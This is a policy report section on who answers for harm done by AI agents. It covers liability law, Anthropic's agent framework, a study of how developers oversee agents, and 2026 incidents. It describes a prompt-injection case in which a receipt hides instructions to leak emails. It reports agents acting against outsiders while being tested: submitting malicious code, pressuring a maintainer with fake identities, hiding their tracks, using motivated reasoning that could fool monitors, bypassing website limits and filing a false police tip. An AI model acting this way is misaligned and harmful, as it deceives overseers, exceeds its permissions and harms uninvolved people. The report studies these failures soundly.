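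Three of its provisions help when it is difficult to find out who caused a harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

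The directive would not help the broadband customer even in an EU country, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data but not purely financial loss. It might help a user whose wellbeing assistant caused a medically recognised psychological injury. It does not apply in England, where claimants must still rely on older product liability rules and the principles the Taskforce describes.

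### Anthropic's four components

Developers have mostly discussed responsibility as a matter of security and product design. In April 2026, Anthropic followed its 2025 framework with *Trustworthy agents in practice*, which describes two main risks. An agent may misread what its user wants and do something with unintended consequences, or an attacker may hijack it through prompt injection. Anthropic expects both to become more serious as agents grow more capable and businesses trust them with more important tasks.

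These risks are real, but in the broadband switch the assistant may have understood its instructions perfectly and met no attacker. It harmed its user because its maker had a financial interest in the outcome, which is the danger that the institute and the CMA both stress. Anthropic had also expressed particular concern in its 2025 framework about agents that actively work against their users. The later post says that getting agents to pursue the right goals is one of the harder unsolved problems, but it mainly discusses when an agent should stop and ask.

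Anthropic divides an agent into four components, using the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The last column below, added for this report, shows which party most often controls each component.

| Component | In the expenses example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the receipts and decides what to do next | The developer |
| Harness, the instructions and guardrails around the model | Tells the agent to flag anything over $100 | The deployer |
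| Tools | Connect the agent to email and expense software | The tool's maker, and whoever connects it |
| Environment | Determines which files and systems the agent can reach | The user or the user's employer |

The division is useful for investigating an accident. Suppose a receipt contains hidden instructions to forward ten private emails to a stranger, and the agent follows them. The model failed to recognise the attack, the harness let it send email without approval, the email tool accepted an unknown address, and the employer had given the agent access to the inbox. An investigator who looked only at the model would miss three other opportunities to prevent the leak.

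But the same list lets each party blame another. Anthropic says that agent security depends on "choices made by every party involved". This is correct as engineering, since a well-trained model can still do harm if a customer gives it too much access. But it is an incomplete guide to responsibility, because it does not specify which choices each party must make, or who should pay if they all acted reasonably and an attack still worked.

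Anthropic is much more specific about what it does itself than about what its customers should do. It trains its models to recognise prompt injection, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside specialists test its systems. It asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. A large bank can turn that advice into rules, but someone using an agent at home may not know which combinations of permissions are dangerous.

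The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has been more concrete about what others should do. Its June 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* lists practices for deployers, including isolating agents from other systems, granting them only the access they need, watching for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keeping logs for investigations. It also gives roles to toolmakers, users, and third parties such as online shops, which may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

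A list like this can turn a vague shared responsibility into specific duties that a court could use. If most deployers kept logs, one that kept none would find it harder to claim it had been careful. The list also expands OpenAI's original three parties to five, and includes shops that never chose to deal with agents. It clarifies duties only if a shop's failure to spot a bad order does not excuse the company whose agent placed it.

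Anthropic's request for shared benchmarks could help in the same way. The company says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they admit uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies companies' own tests. Smakman identified the lack of a clear standard of care as one reason claims fail. A court could measure a developer against a public benchmark, although a developer that passed might also use the result as a defence.

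Anthropic describes practices for addressing hijacking and misunderstanding but only mentions how responsibility is divided among parties. *The Regulation of Delegation* examines responsibility in far more detail, but when it came out, the institute had not yet developed concrete recommendations and planned to do so over the following months.

### What one approval covers

Anthropic gave Claude Code a Plan Mode to spare users repeated requests for permission. The user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent starts, which may well be better than approving many separate steps without much care.

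Approving a whole plan also makes it more important to know what the user meant to approve. If a user approves a plan to "submit all trip expenses" and the agent includes a private dinner, the record will show that the user approved the plan but not whether they understood that it would include the dinner. The problem grows when the agent passes work to other agents. Anthropic says it is still exploring how users can understand and steer work that no longer appears as a single series of actions.

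Anthropic publishes some evidence on how control works in practice. Users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude stops to check with them about twice as often. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its training helps, and an agent that asks more questions on harder tasks is probably safer than one that does not. But much of the extra oversight on difficult tasks then depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that confidently misreads an instruction has no reason to ask, and the user who approved the plan may learn of the mistake only after the money has been spent.

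## 2026: what agents in use and under test showed about human control

Nearly all guidance for agents relies on people to approve an agent's actions, or at least to watch the agent and step in. Until recently, most research on whether people do this was theoretical or used artificial laboratory tasks. By the end of 2026, there was evidence from developers who use agents every day and from agents that had acted against outsiders while nobody was watching.

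### How experienced developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers chose heavy users because they reasoned that anything experts find difficult is probably harder for other people.

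Supervision began before the agent did any work. Some participants spent a long time on settings, such as listing what the agent must never delete. Others kept the defaults, and one could not choose the model because another team had set up the agent. Participants also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately.

The users Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched the agent once it was running. Most never looked at its written reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. They noticed problems indirectly, for instance when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through also worked poorly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. Their explanation fits Anthropic's finding that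 users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend a visible plan and a stop button, but these do little for users who aren't watching.

Most of the supervision the developers described was reviewing finished code. One approved "every single line" of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One participant spent quite a while working out how to change something as minor as a font size. When an agent corrected a fault, developers felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed other parts too.

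The developers coped by taking shortcuts:

- They treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a reliable account of what it had then done.
- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct. In some cases the agent had written the tests.
- They skimmed the agent's output and its summary of the changes.
- In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A log would show complete human approval. OpenAI's white paper had warned that hurried users might approve an agent's work without proper review, but this developer took the time to review the code and lacked the knowledge to judge it.

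Another participant gave the same request to two agents and had more confidence in the result if they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If they run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, both could be wrong close to 10% of the time. Since most agents outside China run on models from three companies, agreement between two agents may be much weaker evidence than it seems.

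Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can check thoroughly. That view is fair to the developers, but it is a problem for guidance that treats the user's approval as a guarantee. The shortcuts also affect who answers for mistakes. One participant imagined a future in which people are "100% responsible for test cases" and never look at the code. They would have more control than the safety driver in Elish's Uber case, since they would decide what to test, but they would still answer for software that nobody had read.

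Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks might make people watch more closely, or leave them with even more to skim. Any bias in the accounts probably makes supervision look better than it is, because most participants were describing their own diligence to colleagues.

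Approval is even weaker under attack. Microsoft found that approval steps often failed in these cases, according to the June 2026 revision of its list of agent failures.

### The July test at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered in July 2026 that agents it was testing had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public cannot use the models in that configuration.

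AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The remaining five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

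Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on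 people being vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI could stop its agents once it knew about the problem, but it had not known for up to three days, which is a loss of control at the level of the organisation running the agent. AISI had given the agents their internet connection, so they had not escaped from anything, and none of them tried to break into its other systems.

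AISI was both deployer and user in this test, and it accepted part of the responsibility. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty task description also implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there. It also contacted other people affected. It said that in future it would allow internet access only with good reason, monitor tests as they happen, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had since done extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring.

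Human approval worked in this case, but the person deciding was the maintainer, who had no connection with the test and never agreed to take part in it. The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious of code from a stranger, while the developers in the Microsoft interviews were judging work they had ordered and wanted to finish. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that approval may be more reliable when the approver has no stake in the agent's success.

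### Whether Mythos 5 made an honest mistake

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. If that was a reasonable misreading of an artificial situation, the incident was an error, and clearer instructions should prevent another. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

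An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

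After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task it kept attacking, and with 16 additions it did so in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The explicit ban stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, so a similar instruction might well have prevented the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits usually appear in the operator's or user's instructions, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary. But a rule that fails 12% of the time does not protect a maintainer well enough. The rule in the earlier case of Summer Yue's inbox had the same weakness, because only the model enforced it.

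The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions also matters for human approval, because Anthropic's guidance depends partly on agents recognising when to stop and ask. Mythos 5 could often recognise the harm when a researcher raised it, but frequently did not consider it while working. In the replays, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model.

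A deployer could try to close the gap by having separate software question the agent before any risky step, but the replays suggest this would help only sometimes. In the replays closest to the real incident, which made few or no additions to the summary, Mythos 5 was more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the models had merely been careless, some of their errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours completing tasks caused it, though they had no access to the details of that training. They also warn that such reasoning can mislead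 a monitor that reads it, because it makes a harmful action look justified.

The agent's actions are therefore better described as misalignment than as error, though AISI's mistakes in setting up the test contributed to them. The misalignment was limited. The agent was still trying to solve AISI's challenge, but by means that AISI had not intended and would have forbidden. This is closer to the reward hacking Chan and colleagues described than to an agent gathering power for its own purposes. The evidence for this interpretation comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they arrived at their actions.

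### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to test whether Mythos 5 was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, along with a reason for caution about the figure.

| Model | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |
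| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs, its reasoning stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of room to continue, so longer tests might have produced more attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs, its reasoning stated that the results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | It was more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of its alignment |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | As for Opus 5 |
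| Opus 5.5 | 0% | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles |

The researchers designed the scenarios to test for this behaviour, and each began after the agent had failed to solve a difficult challenge, so the 60% is not an estimate of what Mythos 5 would do in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful, because it shows that the July incident was not unique to one model or company.

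GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack in a setting where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. That is more reassuring, but newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising a test, and neither can a company using these figures to choose a model for unsupervised work.

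### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic says it had found comparable problems in four earlier incidents of its own, in which Claude was taking part in security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Claude had a better excuse than in AISI's test, because the people running the tests had given it false information. However, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of its incidents. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan for other incidents, and found none as severe.

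On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases from its evaluations and internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

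Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the effects as minimal and considered these cases much less serious than the earlier security incidents. It did not name the agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check how small the effects were.

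Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Under this report's definitions, that is mostly misalignment, because the people who set the tasks did not want Claude to bypass other people's restrictions. The case involving the sensitive form could also have been an error. In the cases from internal use, Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so there was little doubt that it was responsible.

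### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying that it might have information about one of them.

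The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms the notification date. In its statement, the police department reminded technology companies that these cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

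Error is the most likely explanation. Claude was instructed to carry out tasks on whatever page it was given, and filling in a form is an obvious task on a page that has one. It failed to recognise that submitting this form had serious consequences, and the people who designed the exercise had let it act on live pages chosen at random. Asking a person to approve each step would have defeated the purpose of an automated exercise. Ordinary software that blocked every submission to an outside website would have prevented the tip without anyone having to judge it, much as Google's policy engine can block a purchase.

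Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might have caught the earlier security incidents, in which Claude should not have been online. It would probably have missed the false tip, because that exercise was supposed to use real web pages, so cutting off web access matters more in such cases.

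### The people outside

| Case | Kind of failure | Who lost control | Outsiders affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | Misalignment, with errors in the set-up | AISI, for up to three days | A software maintainer and other GitHub users | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's security staff later noticed the traffic |
| Actions on real websites | Mostly misalignment | Anthropic | Website operators, including government agencies | Anthropic |
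| False police tip | Error | Anthropic, for 81 days before it told the police | The police and, if they had acted on the tip, a victim's family | Anthropic |

All of these cases affected people who had not chosen to use an agent. None was misuse, since nobody had directed the agents to attack or deceive outsiders. Chan and colleagues, Gabriel and colleagues and other writers had stressed harm to such people, whereas OpenAI's 2025 guide omitted it and Google's and Anthropic's guides only mentioned it. The maintainer could refuse the code only because reviewing code was already customary in open-source projects. The website operators had no similar chance to refuse.

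AISI advises the public to follow standard security practice and check outside code carefully. This advice is sensible and worked in July, but it leaves much of the extra work to people like the maintainer, who must now consider whether several apparently helpful strangers are one agent. The Frontier Model Forum also gives some of this work to third parties, and neither document settles who should pay for it.

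### Tests, ordinary use and society

These cases are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. They arose in tests or inside a developer, AISI's test ran with the cyber filters off, and the reported harm was small. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But customers' agents do have internet access and often work towards difficult goals with little supervision, so some of the conditions that contributed to the July incident also exist in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only security challenges, so their results do not show whether a model that attacks in one would behave similarly in other tasks, such as booking travel.

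None of the cases shows society losing control. AISI ended its agents' runs by ordinary means once its staff knew what was happening, and Anthropic could restrict its own evaluations. The collective loss of power that Chan and colleagues feared would come mainly through gradual delegation, which incident reports are badly suited to detect. The developer who struggled to change a font size in code an agent had written is a small example of one user's dependence. Showing similar dependence across society would require evidence from whole industries or governments.

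Developers investigated and published much of this evidence themselves. Microsoft researchers conducted the interviews. Anthropic and AISI exchanged findings on the July incident and published separate analyses. AISI is also giving METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts for its own review. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Google DeepMind now plans for agents that may not behave as intended.

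This openness is evidence that the companies did not hide what their agents did. It also shows how much outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police, depend on the companies for that information.
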